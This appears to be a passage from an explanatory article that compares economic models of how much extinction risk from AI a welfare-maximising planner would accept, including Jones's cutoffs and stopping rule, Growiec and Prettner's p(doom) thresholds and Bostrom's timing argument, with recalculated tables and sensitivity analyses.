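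The cutoff for delayed extinction is therefore very sensitive to the discount rate. With θ = 1.5 and 30 percent growth, it rises from 0.085 percent at a discount rate of 0.2 percent to 0.35 percent at 1 percent and 3.3 percent at 5 percent. If people living 50 years from now should count as much as people today, the cutoff for immediate extinction applies instead of the 1.2 percent.

With θ = 1, a planner who discounts at 3 percent would deploy the AI even if extinction after 50 years were certain, because five decades of 30 percent growth outweigh an endless future of 1.75 percent growth. With θ = 2, the planner refuses no matter how small p₄ is, because the assumed immediate risk of 0.003 percent is by itself more than twice the cutoff of 0.0012 percent. The planner would therefore refuse even an AI that was certain to remain correctable.

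Growiec and Prettner also model a risk that rises as people get richer. If the annual hazard rises in proportion to the logarithm of consumption, extinction is eventually certain, and planners with θ of 1.5 or 2 refuse to deploy AI unless the hazard rises almost not at all with consumption. If the hazard instead levels off at a maximum, the baseline planner deploys only if that maximum is about 0.009 percent a year or less. A 10 percent risk of catastrophe between now and 2100 averages 0.14 percent a year, about sixteen times that limit.

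### Why their planner is stricter than Jones's

Growiec and Prettner's cutoff for acceptable risk is about 17 times lower than Jones's, even though three differences between the models favour deployment. Growiec and Prettner assume lower curvature (θ = 1.5, compared with Jones's γ = 2), which leaves more to gain from wealth. They also assume that AI brings faster growth, and they discount the future at 3 percent, compared with an adjusted rate of 2 percent in Jones's baseline.

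The reason is the very high value of a year of life that their welfare formula implies:

u(C) = (C^(1−θ) − 1) / (1−θ)

Here C is consumption as a multiple of subsistence, and a year of life is worth (C^(θ−1) − 1)/(θ−1) years of consumption. Their paper does not state the starting value of C, but the published cutoff reveals it. For θ = 1.5 and the baseline growth and discount rates, the cutoff is approximately

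p₃* ≈ (0.03/√C) · [1/(0.03 + 0.00875) − 1/(0.03 + 0.15)] = 0.61/√C

A cutoff of 0.0028 requires √C to be about 217, which makes C about 47,000. A year of life is worth 2 × (217 − 1), or about 432, years of consumption. With Jones's figure of $40,000 for annual consumption, that is about $17 million for one year of life and $690 million for a 40-year-old with 40 years left, while American policymakers value a whole life at about $10 million.

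Exchanging the two values of life confirms the explanation. If a year of life is worth 6 years of consumption instead of 432 in Growiec and Prettner's baseline, and everything else stays the same, their cutoff rises from 0.28 to 15.8 percent. If it is worth 432 instead of 6 in Jones's baseline, his cutoff falls from 4.9 to 0.08 percent.

The starting value of 47,000 is close to average American consumption in dollars, so Growiec and Prettner may have measured consumption in dollars. That would put subsistence at one dollar a year, which nobody can live on. If subsistence were $400 a year and consumption $40,000, C would be 100, a year of life would be worth 18 years of consumption, and the cutoff would be 6.2 percent.

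A very high value of life could be justified here, because human extinction may be much worse than the sum of the individual deaths, as it also ends everything that people were building together. But the paper does not make this argument for its calibration, and the implied value jumps from 432 to 47,000 when θ goes from 1.5 to 2, which is hard to defend as a judgement about how bad extinction would be. The 0.28 percent is best read as the result of an extreme value of life, and is weak evidence that ordinary attitudes to risk require near-certain safety.

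### Comparing the cutoff with the wrong probability

The cutoff in Jones's model applies to the total risk from AI once it is deployed, measured in equivalents of extinction. Comparing the cutoff with an estimate that hasn't been converted to those terms can reverse the model's advice. For example, if an overall catastrophe probability of 3 percent includes a 50 percent chance that nobody builds such an AI, the risk given that it exists is 6 percent. That is above the 4.9 percent cutoff, so the planner should refuse. An 8 percent chance of losing control counts as a 4 percent risk of extinction if people would keep half of their potential welfare afterwards, so the planner should deploy.

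A hazard of 1 percent a year also looks safely below the cutoff, but it adds up to 4.9 percent after five years.

Growiec and Prettner's cutoffs are even easier to compare with the wrong probability, because their summary says AI should go ahead only if "p(doom)" is below 0.28 percent. That figure applies to p₃, the probability of misalignment once AI has taken over. They illustrate Yann LeCun's estimate, a total below 0.01 percent, with a 50 percent chance that transformative AI arrives and a 1 percent chance each of takeover, misalignment and later failure. Although comparing the total with the cutoff suggests going ahead, the 1 percent chance of misalignment is above the cutoff and leads to refusal. Adding the discounted chance of later failure raises that 1 percent to about 1.2 percent, more than four times the cutoff.

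None of the paper's nine illustrative scenarios has a misalignment probability below 1 percent, so the baseline planner would refuse to deploy in all nine. If a year of life were worth 6 years of consumption, the planner would deploy in the three scenarios that illustrate the estimates of LeCun, the superforecasters and Elon Musk. The component probabilities are the paper's own illustrations, so these results apply to the scenarios and are not advice from those people.

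### Why a cutoff is not a speed limit

These models compare only two options, deploying AI at full speed and refusing it forever. A cutoff of 4.9 percent therefore doesn't imply that someone who believes the risk is 10 percent should favor developing AI at about half its current speed. The models don't include a half-speed option or specify how risky it would be.

According to SIEPR's article, people with a lower tolerance for risk "would accept slower growth in exchange for reduced risk". That roughly fits Jones's first model, where the planner decides how long to use AI and can stop after a few years. It does not follow from the cutoff in his second model, where the planner can only deploy AI or refuse it.

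If a slower option is added to the baseline, the planner also needs to know how much the slower pace reduces the risk, which the model does not provide. Suppose a cautious rollout gave 5 percent growth instead of 10. Welfare if it succeeded would be 350 − 1/0.07, or about 335.7, and the cutoff would fall to 3.2 percent, because a smaller benefit justifies a smaller risk. If the risk at full speed were 10 percent, the planner should reject full speed but choose the cautious rollout if it cut the risk below 3.2 percent. If the risk at full speed were 4 percent, full speed would be better than refusing, and the cautious rollout would be better than both if its risk were below 2.3 percent.

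Refusing is also permanent in these models, since the alternative to AI is ordinary growth forever. If the risk is 10 percent today and could fall to 2 percent with more safety research, the baseline implies only that deploying today is worse than never deploying. It doesn't rule out deploying once the risk has fallen. Tom Houlden's extension of Jones's model, written for the Effective Altruism Forum, adds the option of pausing before deployment. In August 2025 he reported that an error in his code had made it select pauses that were only locally optimal, and that pausing is optimal in some additional cases in the corrected version.

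## Which other assumptions move the acceptable risk

Jones's baseline cutoff of 4.9 percent depends on several assumptions besides the probability of catastrophe. Changing them one at a time shows which can reverse a recommendation. The table's cutoffs for curvature, infinite consumption and halved death rates are the ones Jones published. The rest come from putting other values into his formula.

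| Assumption | Baseline (cutoff 4.9%) | Lower value | Higher value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curvature γ | 2 | 1.01: 35.0% | 3: 1.9% |
| Growth with AI | 10% a year | 5%: 3.2% | Infinite consumption at once: 7.1% |
| Growth without AI | 2% a year | 1%: 7.3% | 3%: 3.4% |
| Value of a year of life | 6 years of consumption | 3: 8.7% | 12: 2.6% |
| Discount rate minus birth rate | 1% a year | 0%: 3.5% | 3%: 5.7% |
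| Death rate with successful AI | 1% a year | 0.5%: 29.0% | 1.1%: 0.02% |

Curvature and the death rate matter far more than the other assumptions, which only move the cutoff between about 2.6 and 8.7 percent. That can still change the advice for a planner who puts the risk at 5 percent. For example, Growiec and Prettner warn that growth without AI may fall below its historical rate because populations are ageing and research is getting harder. If that growth fell to 1 percent a year, the cutoff would be 7.3 percent, and the planner should deploy.

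### Why infinite wealth is worth so little

Jones's full table combines three values of curvature with two assumptions about wealth and two about death rates.

| Curvature | 10% growth, death rate unchanged | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption, death rate unchanged | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| γ = 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
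| γ = 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

If AI makes consumption infinite at once and leaves death rates alone, the cutoff is the product of two fractions:

δ* = 1/(1 + (γ−1)v) × 1/(1 + (γ−1)g₀/r)

Here g₀ is growth without AI, and in the baseline v is 6 and the adjusted discount rate r is 2 percent.

The left-hand fraction is the share of the welfare ceiling that people have not yet reached. With γ = 2, yearly welfare today is 6 and the ceiling is 7, so only a seventh is left to gain. The other fraction accounts for ordinary growth, which would close the same gap more slowly. At 2 percent growth and a 2 percent discount rate, ordinary growth delivers half the value of reaching the ceiling immediately, so AI adds only the other half. Multiplying a seventh by a half gives 7.1 percent.

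With γ = 3 the fractions are 1/13 and 1/3, and the cutoff falls to 2.6 percent. With γ = 1.01 the ceiling is 106, so 94 percent of it is still out of reach. Ordinary growth closes little of that gap, so the cutoff rises to 93.4 percent. At γ = 1 or below there is no ceiling, and the planner accepts any risk short of certain extinction in exchange for infinite wealth. Jones calls that result "unappealing" and takes it as a reason to prefer values of γ above 1.

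Growth of 10 percent a year captures two-thirds of the value of infinite wealth when γ = 2. Stanford GSB Insights (2024) quotes Jones as saying that such growth "would be just as good as a singularity", which is a slight overstatement.

The ceiling may be the wrong assumption, though, because it is based on what a year of life is worth to people today, with today's products. In his summary of Jones, Tom Houlden relays an argument from Philip Trammell that someone with unlimited money now can live better than someone with unlimited money a thousand years ago, because new medicines, foods and devices exist. The ceiling could therefore rise with technology. If successful AI immediately raised it from 7 to 8, and it stayed at 7 without AI, the baseline cutoff would rise from 4.9 to 17.0 percent. Nobody has measured how quickly new products raise the ceiling, which leaves a gap in the case for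 low cutoffs.

### Longer lives

Halving the death rate raises the cutoff from 4.9 to 29.0 percent at γ = 2. Jones explains this by saying that mortality and extinction risk are "in the same units". Both change how many years people live. Extra consumption adds less and less welfare to a year of life as people get richer, but an extra year of life still adds a whole year's welfare.

The arithmetic is simple if wealth drops out of the calculation altogether. Suppose everyone already lives at the welfare ceiling. The value of the future is then the ceiling divided by r, the adjusted discount rate, which includes the death rate. When the death rate falls from 1 to 0.5 percent, r falls from 2 to 1.5 percent and the value of the future rises by a third. The planner deploys as long as

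(1 − δ) × 4/3 > 1

so δ can be as high as 25 percent. The cutoffs for halved mortality at γ = 2 and γ = 3 are all slightly above 25 percent because wealth contributes only a little more. An AI that halved death rates and added nothing to growth would have a cutoff of 25.8 percent in the baseline. One that raised growth to 10 percent but left death rates alone has a cutoff of 4.9 percent.

The formula also gives the fall in death rates the planner needs to accept a given risk. That fall is only a quarter of 1 percent for a 5 percent risk, about 31 percent for a 20 percent risk, and about 94 percent for a 50 percent risk. Even if AI abolished ordinary death, the cutoff would reach only 53 percent, so in the baseline no medical success could justify a 95 percent risk.

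If AI raised ordinary death rates by a tenth, perhaps through accidents or new weapons, the extra deaths would cancel nearly all the benefit of 10 percent growth, and the highest acceptable risk of catastrophe would be close to zero.

Jones assumes that death rates fall on the day of deployment, which is optimistic because treatments take years to test and distribute. But the result holds even with a long delay. If the death rate halved 20 years after deployment, the cutoff would be 22.6 percent.

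AI might also reduce the risk of extinction from other causes, such as pandemics or nuclear war. Growiec and Prettner say this has the same effect as Jones's mortality gain, but they expect it to be small. They put humanity's expected lifespan at a few hundred thousand years or more with only natural risks, and perhaps 10 to 100 times shorter with nuclear and biological weapons included. At an expected lifespan of 10,000 years, removing these risks completely would raise Jones's baseline cutoff only from 4.9 to 5.4 percent. They add that AI could just as well increase these dangers, by designing pathogens or escalating conflicts.

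### Patience pulls both ways

People who care a lot about the distant future usually want more caution about extinction. In Jones's model, caring more about the distant future justifies more caution if there is no mortality gain, but less caution if there is one. The next table assumes that consumption becomes infinite immediately and that γ = 2. Jones published the cutoffs for 1 percent and −0.45 percent, and the others come from the same formula.

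| Discount rate minus birth rate | Death rate unchanged | Death rate halved |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 9.5% | 20.8% |
| 1% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 0% | 4.8% | 52.4% |
| −0.45% | 3.1% | 91.2% |

The discount rate minus the birth rate is negative when births add people faster than discounting reduces the value of their welfare, but adding the death rate keeps the total positive.

If death rates stay the same, infinite wealth is worth at most 50 years of today's consumption per person at γ = 2, even to a planner who doesn't discount the future. This is because ordinary growth would eventually bring people close to maximum utility anyway. The loss from extinction grows without limit as the planner becomes more patient, so the cutoff for acceptable risk approaches zero.

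If AI halves death rates, a lower discount rate raises the value of the future with AI more than the value of the future without it. At −0.45 percent, the adjusted rate is 0.55 percent without AI and 0.05 percent with it. A steady flow of welfare that lasts forever is worth 182 years of today's flow at the higher rate and 2,000 years at the lower one. The future with AI is therefore worth about eleven times as much, and the planner accepts a chance of extinction of up to 91.2 percent. Curvature hardly matters here, since the cutoff at γ = 3 is 91.0 percent.

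Most of that elevenfold gain consists of additional people. Jones holds the birth rate fixed, so a lower death rate makes the population grow half a percentage point faster every year, forever. After a thousand years there would be about 148 times as many people as there would have been otherwise. Jones acknowledges the concern and offers an example without permanent population growth. A fixed number of people, N, are born each year, each lives for LE years, and the planner doesn't discount:

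W = (1 − δ) · N · LE · u(c)

Doubling the length of life doubles W, so the planner accepts a risk of up to 50 percent. That cutoff is still very high, but it is far below 91 percent.

Doubling lifespans in this example also doubles the number of people alive at any time, and the gain comes from that larger population. A planner who cared about average welfare per person per year would see no gain from longer lives, because the average person alive in any given year would be no better off. If that planner discounted at 2 percent, the cutoff would go back to 7.1 percent with infinite wealth, or 4.9 percent with 10 percent growth. Giving no value to longer lives also seems wrong, since most people would pay a great deal to live longer, whether or not the population grew.

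Houlden's April 2024 summary follows a version of the model that separates how people discount their own future years from how the planner discounts later generations. In its example, AI doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years and people discount their own future at 1 percent a year. A lifetime of constant welfare is then worth 67 years instead of 50, which gives a cutoff of 25 percent even with infinite wealth. The 91.2 percent figure comes from the 2023 working paper, where it depends on a nearly zero adjusted discount rate and permanently faster population growth.

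### Counting only people who are alive now

The philosopher Nick Bostrom takes a person-affecting view in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. He compares deploying superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient, because everyone alive today is going to die anyway. In his simplest test, the choice is between launching now and never launching, and the aim is to maximise the remaining years of life. The cutoff is

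1 − (q₀ · L₀) / (q₁ · L₁)

where L₀ and L₁ are remaining life expectancy without and with superintelligence, and q₀ and q₁ are the quality of life in each case. He sets L₀ at 40 years. If medicine could keep everyone at the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, L₁ would be about 1,400 years.

| Life expectancy after success | Same quality of life | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
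|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |
| 60 years | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |

Most of the difference in these cutoffs comes from the assumption about longer lives rather than from ignoring future generations. Jones's formula can be made person-affecting by setting births to zero, dropping pure discounting and giving everyone 40 more years on average. With 10 percent growth and no mortality gain, its cutoff is 5.2 percent, almost the same as the baseline. Leaving out future people shrinks both the loss from extinction and the benefit of growth, because fewer people enjoy it. The cutoff only becomes large when the survivors live longer. It rises to 37.3 percent if average remaining life increases from 40 to 60 years, and to 97.4 percent, close to Bostrom's own figures, if it increases to 1,400 years.

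Two features of the test set the acceptable risk higher than most people would. It values every year of life equally, so doubling the remaining lifespan justifies a risk of death of up to 50 percent. Bostrom grants that few people would accept a 50 percent risk of death for that gain, and he tries versions in which additional years lose value. The test also gives full weight to years many centuries away. With a 3 percent discount rate and no prospect of making AI safer by waiting, he finds that launching is best at a 20 percent risk but never best at 50 percent. His assumptions imply a cutoff of about 44 percent, less than half the undiscounted figure. If life after superintelligence were also twice as good, the cutoff would be about 72 percent.

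### A tenth of people dying, or a one-in-ten chance that everyone does

The main objection to the framework, which Jones raises himself, is that his planner doesn't distinguish these two cases. The reply is that each person's chance of dying is the same in both, and a planner who adds up individual interests has nothing else to count.

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, work out when that reply is valid. Suppose that each year there is a probability M that humanity goes extinct and, if it doesn't, a probability m that any given person dies. A completely selfish person gives next year's welfare the weight

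(1 − M) · (1 − m)

The two risks are interchangeable in this expression, so the reply is correct for someone who cares only about their own life. For someone who cares about their whole family line, which grows at the birth rate b, the weight is

(1 − M) · (1 − m) · (1 + b)

If births exactly replace deaths, (1 − m)(1 + b) equals 1 and only the extinction risk remains, because children can continue a family line after its members die but not after extinction. Growiec and Prettner also consider an evolutionary version in which a child carries on only half of a parent's genes. Births then only partly make up for deaths, so individual deaths still matter somewhat.

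The reply therefore fails for anyone who cares what happens after their own death. But treating births as full insurance oddly implies that a birth completely makes up for a death, so a cure for cancer would be worth nothing to the family line if births fell to match. So the objection casts doubt on Jones's cutoff for halved mortality as well as his treatment of extinction.

In Jones's model, the certain death of a tenth of people is as bad as a 10 percent chance of extinction because the birth rate per person doesn't change, so every later generation is also a tenth smaller. Real populations often recover. If the gap closed by 2 percent a year, the certain death of a tenth would reduce welfare about half as much as a 10 percent chance of extinction in his baseline, and about a fifth as much for the patient planner with a rate of −0.45 percent. This is a reason to give partial catastrophes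 less weight, but it doesn't change the 4.9 percent cutoff, which is for extinction.

Lowering that figure requires assuming that extinction is worse than the loss of everyone's future welfare. The planner can represent this by multiplying the usual loss from extinction, measured against the future without AI, by a factor greater than one.

| Loss from extinction | Cutoff, death rate unchanged | Cutoff, death rate halved |
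|---|---|---|
| As in Jones's model | 4.9% | 29.0% |
| Twice as large | 2.5% | 17.0% |
| Ten times as large | 0.5% | 3.9% |

In their paper on p(doom), Growiec and Prettner argue that if society gives extinction more weight than its true probability, the extra weight works like a higher discount rate, and they already test several rates. This argument doesn't work for a one-time risk at the moment of takeover. Greater aversion to extinction should lower the acceptable risk of immediate extinction, but at their preferred curvature, raising the discount rate from 0.2 to 3 percent increases it.

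*The Paradox of Doom* takes its title from the same mechanism. People who come to believe that extinction is likely discount the future more and have less reason to invest in preventing it, unless they are convinced that a particular measure would reduce the risk. The effect is weak in Jones's model. A planner who learned of an additional 1 percent yearly chance of extinction from causes other than AI would raise the baseline cutoff from 4.9 to 5.5 percent, because there would be less future to lose.

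### Is the probability the most important input?

The grid below compares the six test probabilities with eleven cutoffs to check whether the probability of catastrophe decides between deploying (D) and refusing (R). Each probability is a one-time risk of extinction, given that such AI exists.

| Assumptions | Cutoff | 0.5% | 1% | 5% | 20% | 50% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growiec and Prettner's baseline | 0.28% | R | R | R | R | R | R |
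| Jones, γ = 3 | 1.9% | D | D | R | R | R | R |
| Jones, γ = 2, death rate halved, extinction ten times as bad | 3.9% | D | D | R | R | R | R |
| Jones, γ = 2 (baseline) | 4.9% | D | D | R | R | R | R |
| Jones, γ = 2, infinite wealth | 7.1% | D | D | D | R | R | R |
| Jones, γ = 2, death rate halved | 29.0% | D | D | D | D | R | R |
| Bostrom, 60 more years of life | 33.3% | D | D | D | D | R | R |
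| Jones, γ = 1.01 | 35.0% | D | D | D | D | R | R |
| Jones, γ = 1.01, death rate halved | 57.2% | D | D | D | D | D | R |
| Jones, γ = 2, infinite wealth, death rate halved, rate of −0.45% | 91.2% | D | D | D | D | D | R |
| Bostrom, 1,400 more years of life | 97.1% | D | D | D | D | D | D |
| **Number of cases that deploy** | | 10 | 10 | 7 | 6 | 3 | 1 |

In the top and bottom cases, the other assumptions determine the verdict at every probability tested. In the remaining nine, the verdict depends on the probability, and the probability at which it changes ranges from below 2 percent to above 91 percent.

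For someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 1 percent or less, almost every set of assumptions gives the same answer. This is also true at 95 percent. The probability is the dominant input at these extremes, but not between 5 and 50 percent, a range that includes AI researchers' latest median estimate of 10 percent and their mean of 18.3 percent. At either estimate, Jones's planner with γ = 2 refuses even an AI that would bring infinite wealth, but deploys one that halves death rates.

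The eleven cases are not equally plausible, so the counts in the bottom row give some of them too much weight. Growiec and Prettner's 0.28 percent depends on a value of life many times higher than any government uses. The 91.2 percent depends on population growth that speeds up forever, and the 97.1 percent on lives of 1,400 years with no discounting. Most estimates of curvature are above 1, which counts against the cases with γ = 1.01. Without these cases, the cutoffs run from 1.9 to 33.3 percent. A risk of 1 percent or less is then acceptable in every case, 5 and 20 percent in some, and 50 percent in none.

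For people in that disputed range, the chance that successful AI would lengthen lives may be the most useful thing to estimate. Suppose someone puts the risk of catastrophe at 10 percent and accepts Jones's baseline, but isn't sure whether AI would halve death rates or leave them unchanged. Deploying AI is better than never deploying it if the chance of halving them is above about one in six. If extinction is twice as bad as Jones assumes, that chance has to be nearly one in two.

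## How long to run a risky technology before stopping

In the first model of Jones's working paper, the planner chooses how many years, T, to use AI before switching it off for good. While AI is in use, consumption grows at rate g and humanity faces an annual extinction hazard δ. After T years, consumption is c₀e^(gT) and the chance that humanity has survived is e^(−δT). If humanity survives, consumption stays at c₀e^(gT) forever.

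### The stopping rule

Expected welfare is the chance of surviving multiplied by the welfare that survivors enjoy:

EU = e^(−δT) · N · u(c₀e^(gT)) / ρ

N is the number of people and ρ is the discount rate.

Suppose the planner considers one more year of use. With probability δ it ends the world, which destroys future welfare of N·u(c)/ρ. Otherwise, consumption is higher by a proportion g in every later year, which is worth N·g·c·u′(c)/ρ. The planner should continue as long as the expected loss is smaller than the gain, and dividing both by N·c·u′(c)/ρ reduces that condition to

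δ · v(c) < g

where v(c) is again the value of a year of life. The planner stops at the level of consumption c* where

v(c*) = g/δ

Jones calls g/δ, the growth rate divided by the annual risk of catastrophe, the "A.I. Benefit-Cost" ratio. With 10 percent growth and a 1 percent risk, the ratio is 10. A year of life is worth 6 years of consumption today, so the expected loss from an extra year of AI is 0.06 years of consumption and the gain is 0.10. As people get richer, the value of a year of life rises. When it reaches 10 years of consumption, another year of AI only breaks even.

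The planner never starts running AI if the annual hazard is above g/6, where g is the growth rate with AI. That limit is 0.83 percent with 5 percent growth, 1.67 percent with 10 percent growth, and 5 percent with 30 percent growth. It is the same for every curvature (γ) of 1 or more, because Jones sets the value of a year of life to 6 in each case. The rule fails for curvatures well below 1, where the value of life falls as people get richer. With γ = 0.5 and 10 percent growth, the planner would run AI forever at any hazard below 5 percent.

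### Running times at different hazards

Solving the rule for T gives these formulas when a year of life is worth 6 years of consumption:

T = 1/δ − 6/g, when γ = 1

T = (1/g) · ln[(g/δ + 1)/7], when γ = 2

Jones published the results for hazards of 1 and 2 percent. The other rows are arithmetic from his formulas, with 10 percent growth throughout.

| Annual hazard | γ = 1: years of use | Cumulative risk | γ = 2: years of use | Cumulative risk | γ = 3: years of use | Cumulative risk |
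|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 940 | 61% | 26.7 | 2.6% | 13.7 | 1.4% |
| 0.5% | 140 | 50% | 11.0 | 5.3% | 5.7 | 2.8% |
| 1% | 40 | 33% | 4.5 | 4.4% | 2.4 | 2.4% |
| 1.5% | 6.7 | 10% | 0.9 | 1.4% | 0.5 | 0.7% |
| 2% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the best-known result, the planner with γ = 1 runs the technology for 40 years, during which consumption rises 55-fold and humanity faces a one-in-three risk of extinction. With γ = 2, consumption rises by only 57 percent before the planner stops. Doubling the hazard to 2 percent makes all three planners refuse to run the technology at all. Jones says that our uncertainty about the hazard "surely includes" both of his made-up values.

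Using AI for 940 years, the figure at the top of the γ = 1 column, would multiply consumption by a 41-digit number. No welfare formula is likely to hold over such a range, so the result is better read as a sign that logarithmic welfare sets almost no limit on AI use when the hazard is low.

The effect of faster growth depends heavily on the curvature γ. If growth is 30 percent and the hazard is 1 percent, the planner runs AI until a year of life is worth 30 years of consumption. With γ = 1, that takes 80 years and carries a cumulative risk of 55 percent. With γ = 2, it takes 5.0 years, compared with 4.5 years at 10 percent growth, and the risk rises only from 4.4 to 4.8 percent.

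### Why a safer AI can mean more risk in total

Cutting the annual hazard from 1 to 0.5 percent raises the cumulative risk that the planner accepts, from 33 to 50 percent when γ = 1 and from 4.4 to 5.3 percent when γ = 2, because the planner uses a safer technology for longer. With γ = 1, the running time rises from 40 to 140 years, which more than offsets the lower hazard. The planner is still better off, because the growth from the extra years outweighs the added risk.

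With γ = 1, the cumulative risk keeps rising toward 63 percent as the hazard falls. With γ = 2, it peaks at 5.4 percent, when the hazard is about 0.6 percent a year, and declines as the hazard falls further. At these low hazards, halving the hazard lets consumption roughly double before the planner stops. At 10 percent growth, that doubling takes only about seven years, and those extra years of use add less risk than the lower hazard removes.

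A planner with γ = 2 never accepts a cumulative risk above 5.4 percent, whatever the hazard δ. This limit is also the same for any growth rate g, because g and δ affect the cumulative risk only through their ratio.

### How much the planner gains

The gain from running AI for the best length of time can be small. With γ = 1 and a 1 percent hazard, yearly welfare is 6 without AI and 10 after 40 years of use. Multiplying 10 by the 67 percent chance of survival gives an expected welfare of 6.7, about the same as from a safe doubling of consumption. With γ = 2, running AI for 4.5 years is worth about as much as a safe 9 percent rise in consumption.

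When γ = 1, running AI for 20 years instead of 40 gives up only about a fifth of the gain and cuts the risk of extinction from 33 to 18 percent. Someone with even slight doubts about the welfare formula would probably prefer the 20 years.

Running AI past the optimal stopping time does more harm when γ is 2 than when it is 1. At γ = 2, a planner who should stop after 4.5 years but continues for 10 ends up no better off than if AI had never been used. At γ = 1, the planner can run AI for more than 50 years past the optimal stopping time before losing all the gain from using it.

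### From a published probability to a running time

The next table applies the stopping rule to the test probabilities, spread evenly over 10 or 40 years, with 10 percent growth and γ = 2.

| Test probability | Hazard if spread over 10 years | Years of use | Hazard if spread over 40 years | Years of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.05% | 34 | 0.013% | 47 |
| 1% | 0.10% | 27 | 0.025% | 40 |
| 5% | 0.51% | 11 | 0.13% | 24 |
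| 20% | 2.2% | 0 | 0.56% | 10 |
| 50% | 6.9% | 0 | 1.7% | 0 |
| 95% | 30% | 0 | 7.5% | 0 |

The planner never starts the technology if the total risk of catastrophe is above 15 percent over 10 years, or above 49 percent over 40 years. The limits are the same for γ = 1, but the planner runs the technology far longer when the risk is below them. At a total risk of 20 percent, the planner therefore starts if the risk is spread over 40 years but not if it falls within 10.

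Some of the running times are longer than the period the estimate covers. The 34-year figure in the top row holds only if the hazard stays the same after the first decade. If the danger ended after that decade, a planner who got through it would have no reason to stop.

### What changes when the economy grows without AI

In Jones's first model, all growth comes from AI, so consumption is constant once the planner stops. The growth and the risk all arrive at once, when the planner chooses T. If they arrived year by year instead, the planner would still stop when v(c) = g/δ, as long as there was no growth afterwards.

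Growth from sources other than AI matters much more. In a 2024 post about Jones's paper, Tom Houlden spread the risk over time and let the economy grow 2 percent a year whenever AI is off. In one case the best running time fell from 37 years to 15, and in another the planner went from using AI for a while to not using it at all. The 37 years correspond to Jones's 40, and the two figures differ because Houlden used a curvature of 1.01 instead of 1.

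Ordinary growth at a rate g₀ works against AI in two ways. Only the extra growth, g − g₀, now counts as a benefit of using it. Extinction also destroys a better future, because people would have kept getting richer without AI. For γ = 1 the planner stops when

6 + gT + g₀/ρ = (g − g₀)/δ

and a discount rate of 5 percent gives a running time of 16 years at a 1 percent hazard, close to Houlden's 15. At a discount rate of 2 percent the answer is 10 years, and at 1 percent it is zero. The discount rate, which cancels out of Jones's version, decides here whether the planner uses AI at all.

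| Highest hazard at which the planner uses AI | γ = 1 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| No growth without AI (Jones) | 1.67% | 1.67% |
| 2% growth without AI, discount rate 5% | 1.25% | 0.91% |
| 2% growth without AI, discount rate 2% | 1.14% | 0.62% |
| 2% growth without AI, discount rate 1% | 1.00% | 0.40% |

These limits are calculated from Houlden's set-up. At γ = 2 and a 2 percent discount rate, the planner refuses any risk above 6 percent over 10 years or 22 percent over 40 years, down from 15 and 49 percent. The highest cumulative risk this planner ever accepts falls from 5.4 to 2.1 percent.

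Jones's running times are too long for an economy that would grow anyway, and correcting for this is probably the most important adjustment to make before using them. Houlden found that background growth of 2 percent a year matters less when AI brings 30 percent growth, since it adds little for people who are already that much richer. He also warned against taking his numbers too literally.

### Hazards that rise, persist or come with more people

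Jones assumes the hazard is constant while AI is on. If it changes, the planner stops when v(c) equals g divided by the current δ. This rule works as long as the hazard doesn't fall later. If it might fall, for instance because of safety research, the planner may do better to wait or to continue.

In the version of Growiec and Prettner's model where the hazard rises with the logarithm of consumption, the expected time to extinction if nobody ever switches AI off is

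√(π / (2εg))

where ε is the strength of the link between consumption and risk. Suppose the hazard starts at zero and reaches 1 percent a year once consumption has risen 55-fold, which makes ε equal to 0.0025. The expected time is then 79 years at 10 percent growth and 46 years at 30 percent.

If that rising hazard replaces the constant 1 percent in Jones's model, the planner with γ = 1 still stops after 40 years but faces a cumulative risk of 18 percent instead of 33. With γ = 2, the planner runs AI for 14 years instead of 4.5, and the cumulative risk falls from 4.4 to 2.5 percent. Low risk in the early years is a reason to start but not to continue. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the hazard climbs so steeply with capability that a month at its final rate would carry a catastrophe risk of about 70 percent.

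Jones also assumes that the hazard disappears when the planner switches AI off, while the wealth remains. Both assumptions are doubtful, because dangerous AI systems or knowledge might survive a shutdown, and an economy built around AI might shrink without it. If part of the hazard persists, only the part that stopping would remove belongs in the rule. For example, when half of a 1 percent hazard persists, the running times are 140 years for γ = 1 and 11 years for γ = 2, the same as for a 0.5 percent hazard that disappears completely. If stopping also destroyed some of the gains from AI, the planner would have less reason to start.

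Houlden adds population growth to the model. If the number of people grows at a rate n while AI is on, the rule becomes

v(c*) = g/(δ − n)

because the planner counts an extra person as an offset to the expected loss of life. Half a percent of extra population growth a year again halves a 1 percent hazard, and the running times rise to the same 140 and 11 years. The actual hazard is still 1 percent, though, so the cumulative risk is 75 percent at γ = 1 and 10 percent at γ = 2. If n is as high as δ, the planner never stops. Someone who doubts that a larger population makes up for a risk of extinction should leave n out.

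*Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, a blog post by harsimony (2024), examines the same doubt using Jones's one-time cutoff and does not change the stopping rule. It assumes that successful AI brings unlimited wealth and raises population growth from 1 to 2 percent a year. The highest acceptable one-time risk is then 52 percent if welfare rises in proportion to population, 36 percent if it rises with the logarithm of population, and 8 percent if extra people add even less. The post gives 30 percent for Jones's original model.

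harsimony also asks what would happen to a society that applied such a cutoff at several turning points. A society that accepted a 4.9 percent risk ten times would have a 39 percent chance of extinction overall. The stopping rule avoids this problem when γ is 2, because each successful year makes life more valuable and the next year's risk harder to justify.

### An amount of use, not a date

Jones defines T as "the intensity of using the A.I.", so "4.5 years" is not advice to pause AI development 4.5 years from now. Markus' Academy (2023) describes the choice similarly and offers "years of use" as a way to think about it. Jones's September 2023 draft says that "we run the A.I. for 40 years". The November version changes this to "the equivalent of 40 years", though its summary of results still refers to using AI for 40 years. The SIEPR article presents the result as a chance that AI ends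 humanity "in the next 40 years".

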